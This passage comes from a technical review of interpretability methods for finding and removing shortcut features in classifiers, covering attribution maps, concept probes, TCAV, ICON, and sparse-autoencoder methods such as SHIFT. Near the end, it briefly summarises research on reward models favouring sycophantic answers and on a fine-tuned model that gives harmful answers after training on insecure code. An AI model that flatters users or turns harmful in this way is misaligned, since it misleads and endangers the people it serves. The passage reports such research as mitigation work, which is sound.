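| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The best method for one model was the worst for the other. Results also depended on small choices, such as the baseline for integrated gradients. For BERT, the method's precision ranged from 0.14 with a padding token as the baseline to 0.71 with a mask token. All these results come from a single training run.

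Such disagreement also occurs without artificial shortcuts. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Bastings and colleagues found that, in a review with no inserted tokens, one method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score and two others gave it the lowest.

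In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a summary of the same work, Filippova and Ebert (2022) recommend using the size of the gradient to check BERT classifiers. The test supports this for shortcuts made of a few specific words. But even a perfect map marks the same two tokens whichever order they come in, so it doesn't reveal a rule based on their order. The test also evaluated maps only from models that used the tokens. Without maps from a model for which the tokens had no meaning, like the balanced networks of Clark and colleagues, it is unclear how much the maps succeeded because the tokens were unusual.

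### Better maps without better predictions

If a bad map is a sign of a shortcut, training a network to produce a better map should make it rely less on the shortcut. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this on chest X-rays. In one task, detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the training patients with the condition came from one hospital collection and 10% from another, and the researchers reversed these shares for the test. In the other task, detecting pneumonia, the possible shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

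Viviano and colleagues marked the relevant region of the training images and used it in several ways. One method shuffled the pixels outside the region, another penalised differences between the network's activations for the original and shuffled images, and a third penalised large gradients outside the region. The table gives AUROC on the reversed test data and the overlap between the brightest part of the map and the marked region, where an overlap of 1 is a perfect match.

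| Training method | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Activation penalty | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

In the heart task, the activation penalty improved the maps greatly but the predictions only slightly. Shuffling the pixels gave the best predictions on average and left the maps almost unchanged, although its results varied more between runs. In the pneumonia task, the networks with the best maps predicted no better than chance, while shuffling improved the predictions and made the maps worse.

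Maps and predictions improved together on artificial images, where the networks had to tell one cross from two and a box in a corner revealed the answer. That shortcut had its own location, separate from the crosses. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always have a separate location in real images. For example, if two hospitals' machines produce slightly different contrast, the difference appears in the heart as well as at the edges of the image. A network can then use the contrast as a shortcut while its map highlights the correct region.

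### Features that share the same pixels

Colour and shape can also be hard to tell apart on an attribution map, because both come from the same pixels. Google PAIR gives the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs by the animal's colour. Its maps correctly highlight the face and body as the source of the information, but a person could easily conclude that the classifier recognises the animals by their shape.

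An attribution map can show which pixels counted without showing which feature the network used. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness p = 2 and q = 1. One classifier measures their overall brightness, p + q, and another measures the edge between them, p − q. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give the pixels scores of 2 and 1 for the first classifier, and 2 and −1 for the second. If the map shows only the size of the scores, it is identical for both. The signs distinguish the classifiers here, but in a real picture with thousands of pixels, a person can't tell from a mixture of positive and negative scores whether the network used colour, texture or outline.

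A finer map doesn't help, because it still assigns scores to positions. Lee and colleagues could use heatmaps to tell a digit classifier from a photograph classifier because the digit and the photograph were side by side. If the secondary feature had been the digit's colour instead, both classifiers' maps could have covered the digit.

Many of the text features in the Redwood study overlap in this way. The same words can make a passage both gloomy and hesitant, and the words that make a Spanish statement false are also Spanish words. A map over those words can't show which property the model used. Concept vectors address this by scoring a named property instead of a position.

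## Concept probes: what a network encodes and what it uses

A network may represent two features differently in its activations even when they share the same pixels or words. Probes and concept vectors compare the network's activations on inputs that have a concept with its activations on inputs that don't. A clear difference suggests that the network encodes the concept, but doesn't show that the network uses it. If the concept is correlated with another in the examples, the difference may come from the other concept.

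### Fitting a probe

A linear probe reads the activations z in one layer of a finished network, whose weights stay fixed. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives the formula

φ(z) = wᵀz + b

where w contains one weight per neuron and b is a constant. The auditor runs labelled inputs through the network, records their activations, and adjusts w and b until the sign of φ(z) matches the concept labels as closely as possible. The result is the probe's accuracy on labelled inputs held back from the fitting.

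A flexible probe may learn the concept from its own training examples instead of finding it in the activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that researchers introduced control tasks to detect this. These tasks give each word a random label. If a probe predicts the random labels almost as well as it predicts the real ones, it has mostly memorised words.

### From a direction to a TCAV score

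*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the weights of such a classifier instead of its accuracy. For the concept "striped", an auditor collects a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The striped photographs need not come from the network's training data. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

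Testing with CAVs (TCAV) measures whether a small step in this direction raises the score of a class. For an input x with activations z,

S(x) = ∇h(z) · v

where h is the part of the network that computes the class score from z. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S is positive:

TCAV = (inputs of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all inputs of the class)

If TCAV is 0.9 for the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", moving the network's activations slightly in the "striped" direction raises the zebra score for 90% of zebra photographs. A value of 0.5 is neutral. TCAV measures how often the score rises, not by how much. The class score is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so its gradient at that layer is the same for every input, and TCAV can only be 0 or 1 there, however small the effect.

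Even a random set of photographs produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In widely used image networks, the method linked red to fire engines and "female" to aprons.

They also tested correlated features by training four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In one training set the caption always named the right class, and in the others it was sometimes wrong. They then measured how much each network relied on the picture itself by testing its accuracy on photographs without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Every network relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs, while for cucumbers the picture mattered more as the captions became less reliable.

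The caption and the picture were tied in the training data, but the researchers separated them for the CAVs by making caption examples with all the other pixels shuffled. An auditor who has only tied examples can't make the same comparison.

### Two ways to estimate a direction

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that a classifier's weights often point in the wrong direction. The classifier only has to separate two sets of examples, so its weights also compensate for variation that has nothing to do with the concept. They propose a pattern-based CAV, which uses the covariance between the activations and the concept label t:

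v = cov(z, t) / var(t)

For a yes-or-no concept, this vector points from the average activations without the concept to the average activations with it.

A two-neuron layer, similar to one of their examples, shows the difference. Suppose the concept raises both activations by 1, so its true direction is (1, 1), and the class score is z₁ − z₂. The concept then has no effect on the class score. Now suppose unrelated variation has a variance of 4 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. The classifier that best separates the examples gives the noisier neuron less weight, so its direction is (¼, 1). This gives a sensitivity of ¼ − 1 = −¾ for every input and a TCAV score of 0, as if the concept always counted against the class. Swapping the variances gives a sensitivity of +¾ and a TCAV score of 1, although the concept still has no effect on the class score. The pattern-based CAV is (1, 1), which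 gives a sensitivity of 0 in both cases.

To test this on image networks, Pahde and colleagues compared each estimated direction with the change in activations when the same picture gained or lost the concept. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined. These CAVs also helped more when the researchers retrained that network to ignore brightness added to hand X-rays or timestamps added to skin photographs. On the skin photographs, the share of relevance on the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern-based CAV and to 0.54 with the best ordinary CAV. The differences were much smaller in two other network designs.

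The covariance formula doesn't separate correlated concepts, a problem Pahde and colleagues leave to future work. When two concepts always occur together, both CAVs point along a + b, the sum of the concepts' effects on the activations. The probes in the Redwood study roughly did this too. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from photographs of celebrities, where beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. The CAVs for the two concepts pointed in nearly the same direction, and steering an image generator towards "necktie" also added facial hair.

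### When a probe reads the outcome

A probe can also succeed when the network contains no information about the concept. Suppose an auditing dataset has 500 malignant and 500 benign skin lesions, and a ruler lies beside 450 of the malignant ones and 50 of the benign ones. The network responds only to the lesion. Its last hidden layer has a single activation, which is +1 for malignant and −1 for benign.

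A probe for "ruler" can predict a ruler whenever the activation is +1. It will correctly classify 450 malignant lesions with a ruler and 450 benign lesions without one, so its accuracy is 90%. If the auditor had used photographs with a ruler beside half of the lesions in each class, no probe could have done better than 50%.

Both kinds of CAV fail here too. The average activation is 0.8 with a ruler and −0.8 without, so the CAV for "ruler" points towards "malignant" and TCAV is 1. Repeating the procedure with other photographs from this dataset would give the same result, so the concept would pass the significance test. A control task wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the probe is reading real information about the lesion from the activation.

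*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A concept is weakly decodable if a probe can predict it on inputs like those used to fit the probe. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without refitting, can still predict it after someone changes the parts of the input that determine the concept. The ruler probe would fail the strong test because pasting rulers into the photographs wouldn't change the activation.

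### Information a network doesn't need

Even if a concept is strongly decodable, the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first. In one version of the dataset, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. They then fitted probes for tense on other sentences, in the past and present tenses.

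The probes were right 78% to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. That was within two points of their accuracy on networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of the information was already in the word vectors before the networks learned the task. In another comparison, starting with random word vectors lowered the probes' accuracy from 75–84% to 60–63%.

A network may also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, even though linear probes read the count from them poorly. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but those activations no longer affected the answer.

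Testing whether a network uses a concept requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues, who found a concept's direction with a probe, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how the model's performance changed. But the probe's direction may be a poor guide to what affects the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment that disabled features related to a probe for truth in a language model. Disabling features chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as disabling those most closely aligned with the probe.

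When two concepts are correlated, the probe's direction may be a + b, the sum of the directions for each concept. Removing it then changes both concepts, so a drop in performance doesn't show which one the network was using.

### ICON: dividing up a layer's variance

Rane and colleagues argue that probes and CAVs go wrong because they examine one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, considers all the labelled concepts together with the outcome (the class or value the network should predict) and estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each one explains.

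ICON first rescales all the variables to have mean 0 and variance 1. It then uses partial least squares to find a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the concepts and outcome that have the largest possible covariance. ICON subtracts what this pair of sums accounts for and looks for the next pair. It stops when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

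Next, ICON divides each pair's explained variance among the original concepts and the outcome. It orders them by the square of their weight in the sum and adds them to a regression in that order. Each one receives credit only for variance that the earlier ones left unexplained, so anything two concepts share goes to the stronger one. The total for concept k is

share(k) = Σᵢ gᵢ · ΔSSᵢₖ / Var(layer)

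where ΔSSᵢₖ is the variance that k newly explains in the i-th sum of activations, and gᵢ converts this into variance in the whole layer. These shares and the unexplained share add up to 1. A large unexplained share means that the list of concepts is incomplete or that the network encodes some of them in a nonlinear way.

In the ruler example, the activation has a correlation of 1 with the outcome and 0.8 with the ruler. The outcome therefore comes first and explains the activation completely, so the ruler correctly gets a share of zero.

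Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial images, for which they could calculate the true shares. They trained 90 networks and defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the images. The table gives the typical error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means a method recovered the true shares exactly.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
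| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes and CAVs, because their scores aren't meant to be shares of variance. But a more basic problem with the probes is that their score for an irrelevant concept rose at least eightfold as its correlation with a relevant concept rose from 0 to 0.6, while ICON's score rose by at most a fifth.

ICON's shares in the hidden layers still describe what a network encodes, which can include concepts it doesn't use. Concepts that affected the image but had nothing to do with the label made up between 32% and 46% of the true shares in the last hidden layer, but only 1% or 2% at the output. The output is therefore the most informative layer for finding a shortcut, and there ICON was no better than partial R², an older statistic that credits a concept only with variance that nothing else explains.

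### Skin lesions with an added artifact

The researchers next trained ten networks on skin photographs, adding the outline of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. They audited all ten on the same set of photographs, where the correlation between the outline and melanoma was 0.30. As the outline became more common in training, its share of the variance that ICON could explain at the output rose from about zero to 43%.

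They then audited the clean network, trained without the artifact, while raising the correlation in the auditing data from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's share for the microscope stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The probe's share rose to as much as 12%, and the CAV scores stayed high and fluctuated. In a similar test, they added a timestamp that was absent from every network's training data and correlated it with the microscope. ICON's share for the timestamp again stayed below 1%, while the pattern-based CAV's share was about 9%.

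Rane and colleagues assume that a network can't rely on an artifact it has never seen. That assumption is reasonable for a learned association, but the network may still react to the artifact. In the experiment by Nauta and colleagues, a classifier trained without coloured patches still missed more cancers when patches were present.

### When shared variance goes to the wrong concept

ICON's rule for shared variance reduces false alarms, but it can also miss a feature that the network uses. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine how to divide shared variance, and describe their rule as a convention that suits screening.

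Suppose the correlation between rulers and the outcome is 0.95, and the network's output is 0.55 times the outcome plus 0.45 times the ruler. The outcome stands for whatever the network detects in the lesion itself. The outcome's covariance with the output is slightly higher than the ruler's, so ICON puts the outcome first and gives it 98% of the variance. The table compares the ruler's share under this rule and three others, for this network and for one that ignores rulers.

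| How the method treats shared variance | Network that ignores rulers | Network that uses both |
|---|---|---|
| Credits it to every concept (marginal R²) | 90% | 97% |
| Averages over all orders (Shapley R²) | 45% | 50% |
| Credits it to no concept (partial R²) | 0% | 2% |
| Credits it to the strongest (ICON) | 0% | 2% |

None of the methods separates the two networks clearly. If the weights were 0.45 for the outcome and 0.55 for the ruler, ICON would give the ruler 98% of the credit. When two variables with a correlation of r both contribute positively to a score like this one, the weaker can receive at most (1 − r)/2, which is 35% at a correlation of 0.30 and 3% at 0.94. If the two columns of labels are identical and have equal weights, the order is arbitrary and whichever concept comes first gets all the credit.

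This limits what the skin-lesion tests can show. The researchers showed that ICON detects an artifact the network uses when the correlation is 0.30. At high correlations, they tested only artifacts that the network had never seen. A score below 1% was correct for the clean network, but a network that relied moderately on the microscope might have scored almost as low.

Labelling errors can also put the concepts in the wrong order. If a network uses rulers but the ruler labels have a correlation of only 0.9 with the actual rulers, an unused concept whose correlation with the rulers is 0.95 will rank first. ICON reports the weights, so an auditor can at least see when two concepts have nearly equal weights. Rane and colleagues recommend running a targeted test on any concept that ICON highlights. When features are tied, the concepts that receive almost no credit need testing too.

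### Sex and binge drinking in brain scans

In one of their medical applications, the correlation was much weaker, about 0.23 between sex and binge drinking. A network learned to tell from brain scans whether middle-aged and older adults binge-drank, and it was right 60.0% of the time, where chance is 50%.

ICON's share for sex grew from the early layers to the output, where it was the largest of any concept. Once ICON had accounted for sex, the outcome explained almost nothing more. The probe also scored sex highly, but it did the same for the outcome, body mass index and past addiction, so it was unclear what the network had learned. The researchers then trained a new network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was only 53.3%, so about two thirds of the original network's advantage over chance had depended on the correlation with sex.

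In a second application, a network predicted people's ages from brain scans. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the output to age, less than 1% to a few other concepts, and left about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status highest after age. This ranking is easy to explain without a shortcut, since retired people tend to be older.

The researchers tried to check each suspected concept by removing its correlation with age from the test data. They couldn't do this for employment status because the youngest groups contained no retired people. A different statistical test found no clear sign that the predictions depended on employment status after accounting for age and the other suspected concepts. It did find small dependencies on the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age.

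### Hiding the concept

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, avoid the problem of dividing up shared variance by changing the picture. Their method uses a vision-language model, which can compare pictures with descriptions, to find the 50 pictures that best match a concept such as "smiling". The same model locates the concept in each picture, and the method covers that area. If M(x) is the class probability for the original picture and M(x̃) the probability for the covered one, then

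attribution = M(x) − M(x̃)

The method averages this over the pictures and divides by the standard deviation, so that erratic results count for less.

For a standard image network on photographs of celebrities, the method's ranking of concepts had a correlation of 0.615 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.319 for TCAV. On everyday scenes the figures were 0.315 and 0.030. But the reference rankings also came from covering concepts and measuring the change in the output, which favours a method that does the same.

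Tokas and colleagues therefore ran another test. They added a coloured block to the training pictures, with a different colour for each class, and trained networks with the block in anywhere from 0% to 100% of the pictures. As a network relies more on the block, the real concepts should matter less to it. Hide and Seek's scores followed this decline, with correlations of 0.85 for the celebrity photographs and 0.82 for the everyday scenes. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42. The researchers didn't score the block itself, so the test doesn't show whether Hide and Seek could have identified it.

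Hiding one of two tied features can work where dividing up variance fails, because it creates conflict cases, in which one feature appears without the other. Take an image of a cow on grass. If a network uses only the cow, its output will change only when the cow is hidden. If it requires both features, hiding either one will change the output, and if it accepts either, hiding just one will not. So, unlike integrated gradients, hiding can in principle distinguish "A and B" from "A or B".

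Tokas and colleagues' method only works if the vision-language model can locate the two concepts separately and the network treats a covered area as a missing feature rather than something strange. They warn that closely related concepts may not be separable. The method also can't hide a concept that has no particular location, such as lighting, and covering an animal removes its colour along with its shape.

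### Scoring single neurons

Le and colleagues look for individual neurons that respond to a secondary feature. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, they make a heatmap of the picture and keep only the brightest area. The neuron spurious score is the share of this area that falls on the secondary feature, averaged over N pictures:

sᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ (bright area of neuron i on the feature in picture j) / (whole bright area)

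A neuron that always focuses on the coloured patch in a skin photograph scores 1, and one that never does scores 0. To calculate the score, someone has to mark the patch in each photograph, and the heatmaps have to be reliable.

The table compares the average score with worst-group accuracy, which here is the accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch pasted in. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer design. Reweighting refits only the last layer, on data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

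| Network | Worst-group accuracy | Average neuron score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18, reweighted | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, pruned throughout | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/16, reweighted | 0.76 | 0.26 |

Reweighting nearly doubled ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy but barely changed its average score, because it changed how the last layer combined the neurons, not what the neurons responded to. The transformer had a lower average score than ResNet-18 but did far worse on the patched lesions. A network with a low average score may therefore still rely on the shortcut.

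Individual scores weren't much better as a guide to what to remove. When Le and colleagues disconnected only the neurons in ResNet-18 with scores above 0.7, worst-group accuracy rose only from 0.37 to 0.40. They also cut connections throughout the network that seemed to handle patches. This made accuracy on malignant lesions similar with and without a patch, but accuracy on those without one fell from 57% to 49%. Some of the connections must also have carried information about the cancer. Many individual neurons likewise responded to the patch in some photographs and to the lesion in others.

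## Sparse features: finding and removing the unintended signal

Disconnecting a neuron that responds to both the patch and the lesion can remove information about both. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let an auditor work instead with the features of a learned dictionary, many of which respond to one recognisable thing. The auditor can then inspect the features that a classifier uses and switch off those unrelated to the task.

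### Splitting activations into features

If x is the list of activations at one place in a network, an SAE writes it as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, and together these directions form the dictionary. The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of dictionary feature i on input x. It is never negative and is zero for most features. The term b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activations that the dictionary does not reproduce. Dictionary features are directions in activation space, unlike grass or gender, which are properties of the input.

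Training an SAE minimises the squared size of ε(x) plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ(x). The penalty keeps most features inactive. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used dictionaries with 8 or 64 times as many features as the layer has activations.

To find out whether a classifier uses a dictionary feature, they set it to zero and measure the change in some output m, such as the loss:

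effect of feature i = m(with fᵢ = 0) − m(unchanged)

If the classifier computes its score directly from these activations as a weighted sum w·x, the feature contributes exactly fᵢ(w·vᵢ). A feature with an activation of 4 and w·vᵢ = 0.5 adds 2 to the score, so setting the feature to zero lowers the score by 2. Measuring the effect of removing a feature in an earlier layer requires running the rest of the network again, which takes too long for tens of thousands of features. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients, as −fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ. This estimate is inaccurate in some early layers, so they average the gradient over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value, much as integrated gradients do.

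Removing one feature at a time can understate the importance of two correlated signals. Suppose gender and profession each add 4 to the log-odds of the correct answer. The loss is 0.0003 with both, 0.018 with only one and 0.69 with neither. Each signal seems to matter little because the other can replace it. Both still have a larger effect than a feature the classifier ignores, so they should appear in a ranking of features by effect.

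### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues used this ranking in a method called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could use either gender or profession without error. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

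They trained linear classifiers on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million weights) and Google's Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). They then estimated which dictionary features affected the classifiers' answers on the biased training set, and found 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

Next, they examined each feature by hand, looking at the texts that activated it most and the words it made the language model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features irrelevant to profession. One, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They set all of these features to zero and, in a final optional step, retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

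The table gives accuracy at predicting profession on the balanced test set. The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data with profession labels.

| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
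| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched the oracle, although no labelled conflict cases (male nurses and female professors) were used in training, retraining or choosing features, only in the final test. A person supplied the missing information, knowing that the classes were meant to be professions and being able to recognise a feature about gender.

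Retraining on biased data could have brought the shortcut back, because the error ε(x) stays in the activations and any information about gender in it would still have separated the two classes. But the retrained Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's gender only 52.0% of the time, down from 87.4% for the original, so little usable information about gender can have remained.

For Gemma, most of the gain came from retraining. Before retraining, SHIFT did worse than a simpler method that trains a classifier on how closely the activations match a list of named concepts. That method, which also needs no conflict cases, reached 90.2% on average and 86.7% on the worst group.

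### A list of words would have done

Biographies reveal gender mostly through a few words, such as "she" and "Mr". Critics of the experiment deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary linear classifier on what was left. With activations from an early layer of Pythia, the classifier scored 93.7% on average and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With activations from the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, it scored 86.5%. A classifier trained only on another language model's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, scored 92.7%.

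They also found that 10 of the 55 Pythia features came from this embedding stage, where each word still has its own vector. Removing only those 10 gave an accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for removing all 55. Removing the other 45 gave a worst-group accuracy of only 58.5%. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) report the same pattern in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Accuracy rose from 59% to 86% when they removed features only at the embedding, and to 88% when they removed features throughout the network. A dictionary that only recognised certain words would have been enough for most of the improvement.

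The critics attribute this to the dataset, not to SHIFT. Their comparison somewhat favours word deletion, because a team can delete gendered words only if it already suspects gender, whereas someone reading through the features could discover the gender signal. Word deletion also doesn't work against a feature such as lying, which no particular words reveal. For the same reason, success on the biographies is weak evidence that an SAE could isolate lying.

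### Harder tests

Karvonen and colleagues extended the test to architects and journalists, and to Amazon reviews in which the product type was tied to the rating. They replaced the human reader with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each dictionary feature related to each concept. Its agreement with human ratings was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

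The classifiers trained on Pythia mostly used gender, while those trained on Gemma mostly used profession. For Gemma, the researchers therefore treated gender as the intended feature and removed the profession features. The table gives the best result from any of their SAEs, so it shows what is possible more than what an auditor should expect.

| Model | Professions | Intended feature | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
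|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Professor, nurse | Profession | 72% | 91% |
| Pythia | Architect, journalist | Profession | 63% | 88% |
| Gemma | Professor, nurse | Gender | 64% | 83% |
| Gemma | Architect, journalist | Gender | 69% | 94% |

The Gemma classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on professors and nurses showed the opposite result, relying more on gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that the batch size and learning rate affected which feature a classifier used, and the layer may matter too. An auditor should therefore examine the classifier in use, since a copy retrained on the same data may have learned the other feature.

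They also reached 90% on the original Pythia task with a single SAE of a newer type at a late layer. This partly answers the criticism, because the SAE could isolate gender after the network had combined information from many words. But that information still came from easily recognised words. They report similar findings for the Amazon reviews, where the concepts are less tied to particular words.

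This automated test became part of SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked the score on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. A perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features instead of 10, better dictionaries tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). Chanin advises against using the score to compare SAEs. The improvements in the biography classifiers are still real, but a higher score is poor evidence that one dictionary separates two concepts better than another.

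The critics had asked for tests on concepts that matter for safety, such as whether a reward model favours correct answers or flattering ones. Two recent methods apply to reward models. *SteerRM* (2026) generates pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finds the dictionary features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them. A sparse decomposition doesn't determine which coordinate stands for which attribute, so *BiasReducer* (2026) trains chosen coordinates to represent length, sycophancy or confidence. Both methods require someone to name the suspected attribute first, so they lose SHIFT's main advantage.

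### A tie between a task and a persona

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a correlation that no word list could remove, and uses no SAE. A language model fine-tuned on insecure code written as if by a malicious programmer can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Every training example contains both the task (writing insecure code) and the malicious persona, so the data don't separate them.

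Their method fine-tunes the model once and finds the strongest direction in each layer's weight changes, described by two vectors u and v. It then discards the changes and fine-tunes again from the start, removing that direction from every gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

In a coding model with 32 billion weights, this removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced misaligned answers to about a fifth.

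SHIFT deletes a concept from the activations. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue against deletion because the model may need the concept for legitimate purposes. Their method only prevents fine-tuning from adding new reliance on it. But their proof assumes that the unintended factor produces much larger gradients than the task, and that the task is spread over many directions. If the intended feature were the simpler and stronger one, the method would remove that feature instead. They recommend inspecting the direction before removing it, so this method also depends on a person's judgement about what was intended.

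### When the dictionary merges two concepts

SHIFT works only if the dictionary has separate features for the two concepts. If the concepts always occur together in the SAE's training data, the training objective favours merging them into one feature. Suppose gender and profession add perpendicular vectors a and b, each of length 1, to the activations. Two separate features reproduce a + b exactly, with activations that add up to 2. A single feature pointing along a + b also reproduces it exactly, but with an activation of √2, about 1.41, so its sparsity penalty is smaller. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states the general result that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always co-occur.

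The biography experiments avoided this problem because researchers train such dictionaries on general text. Karvonen and colleagues used The Pile, a large, varied collection that must include plenty of female professors and male nurses. SHIFT needs no *labelled* conflict cases, but it benefits from unlabelled ones in the dictionary's training text. A dictionary trained only on the biased biographies would probably have merged gender and profession. There seems to be no published test of SHIFT with such a dictionary.

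Weaker correlations can also cause merging if the dictionary is too small. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from two features. One was present 20% of the time when the other was present and 10% of the time when the other was absent. An SAE with room for only one feature mixed some of the other feature into it, unless the sparsity penalty was high. An SAE with room for two learned both correctly despite the correlation.

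Real language models probably have more features than any dictionary has room for. To look for mixing in SAEs trained on these models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to each SAE and continued the training. If an old feature had contained part of a new one, losing that part should shift the old feature along the new one's direction. The shift was much smaller in larger dictionaries, but it was still greater than chance with 65,536 features.

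A larger dictionary can have a different problem, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) traces to the sparsity penalty. If one feature occurs only together with a broader one, the SAE can put both into the narrower feature and leave the broader one inactive. For example, a feature for "actress" could include the direction for "female", while the "female" feature stays at zero whenever "actress" appears. An auditor who removed only the "female" feature would leave some information about gender in place.

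Marks and colleagues provide some evidence of what happens when an auditor has to work with mixed units. They used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender in Pythia, then removed them. Worst-group accuracy rose to only 41.5%, compared with 62.9% when they removed dictionary features chosen in the same way. In Gemma, removing 43 neurons lowered worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6%, because the neurons that carried gender were also useful for profession. An auditor with a merged dictionary feature would face the same choice between keeping the shortcut and losing part of the intended signal.

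### Fifty labelled photographs

An auditor who already suspects a secondary feature can label a small set of images for it instead of reading through dictionary features. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) train an SAE on an image classifier's last hidden layer. They measure how strongly each dictionary feature correlates with the secondary feature in a few labelled photographs. They set the 1% of dictionary features with the strongest correlation to zero, rebuild the activations from the rest, and pass them to the classifier's unchanged final layer.

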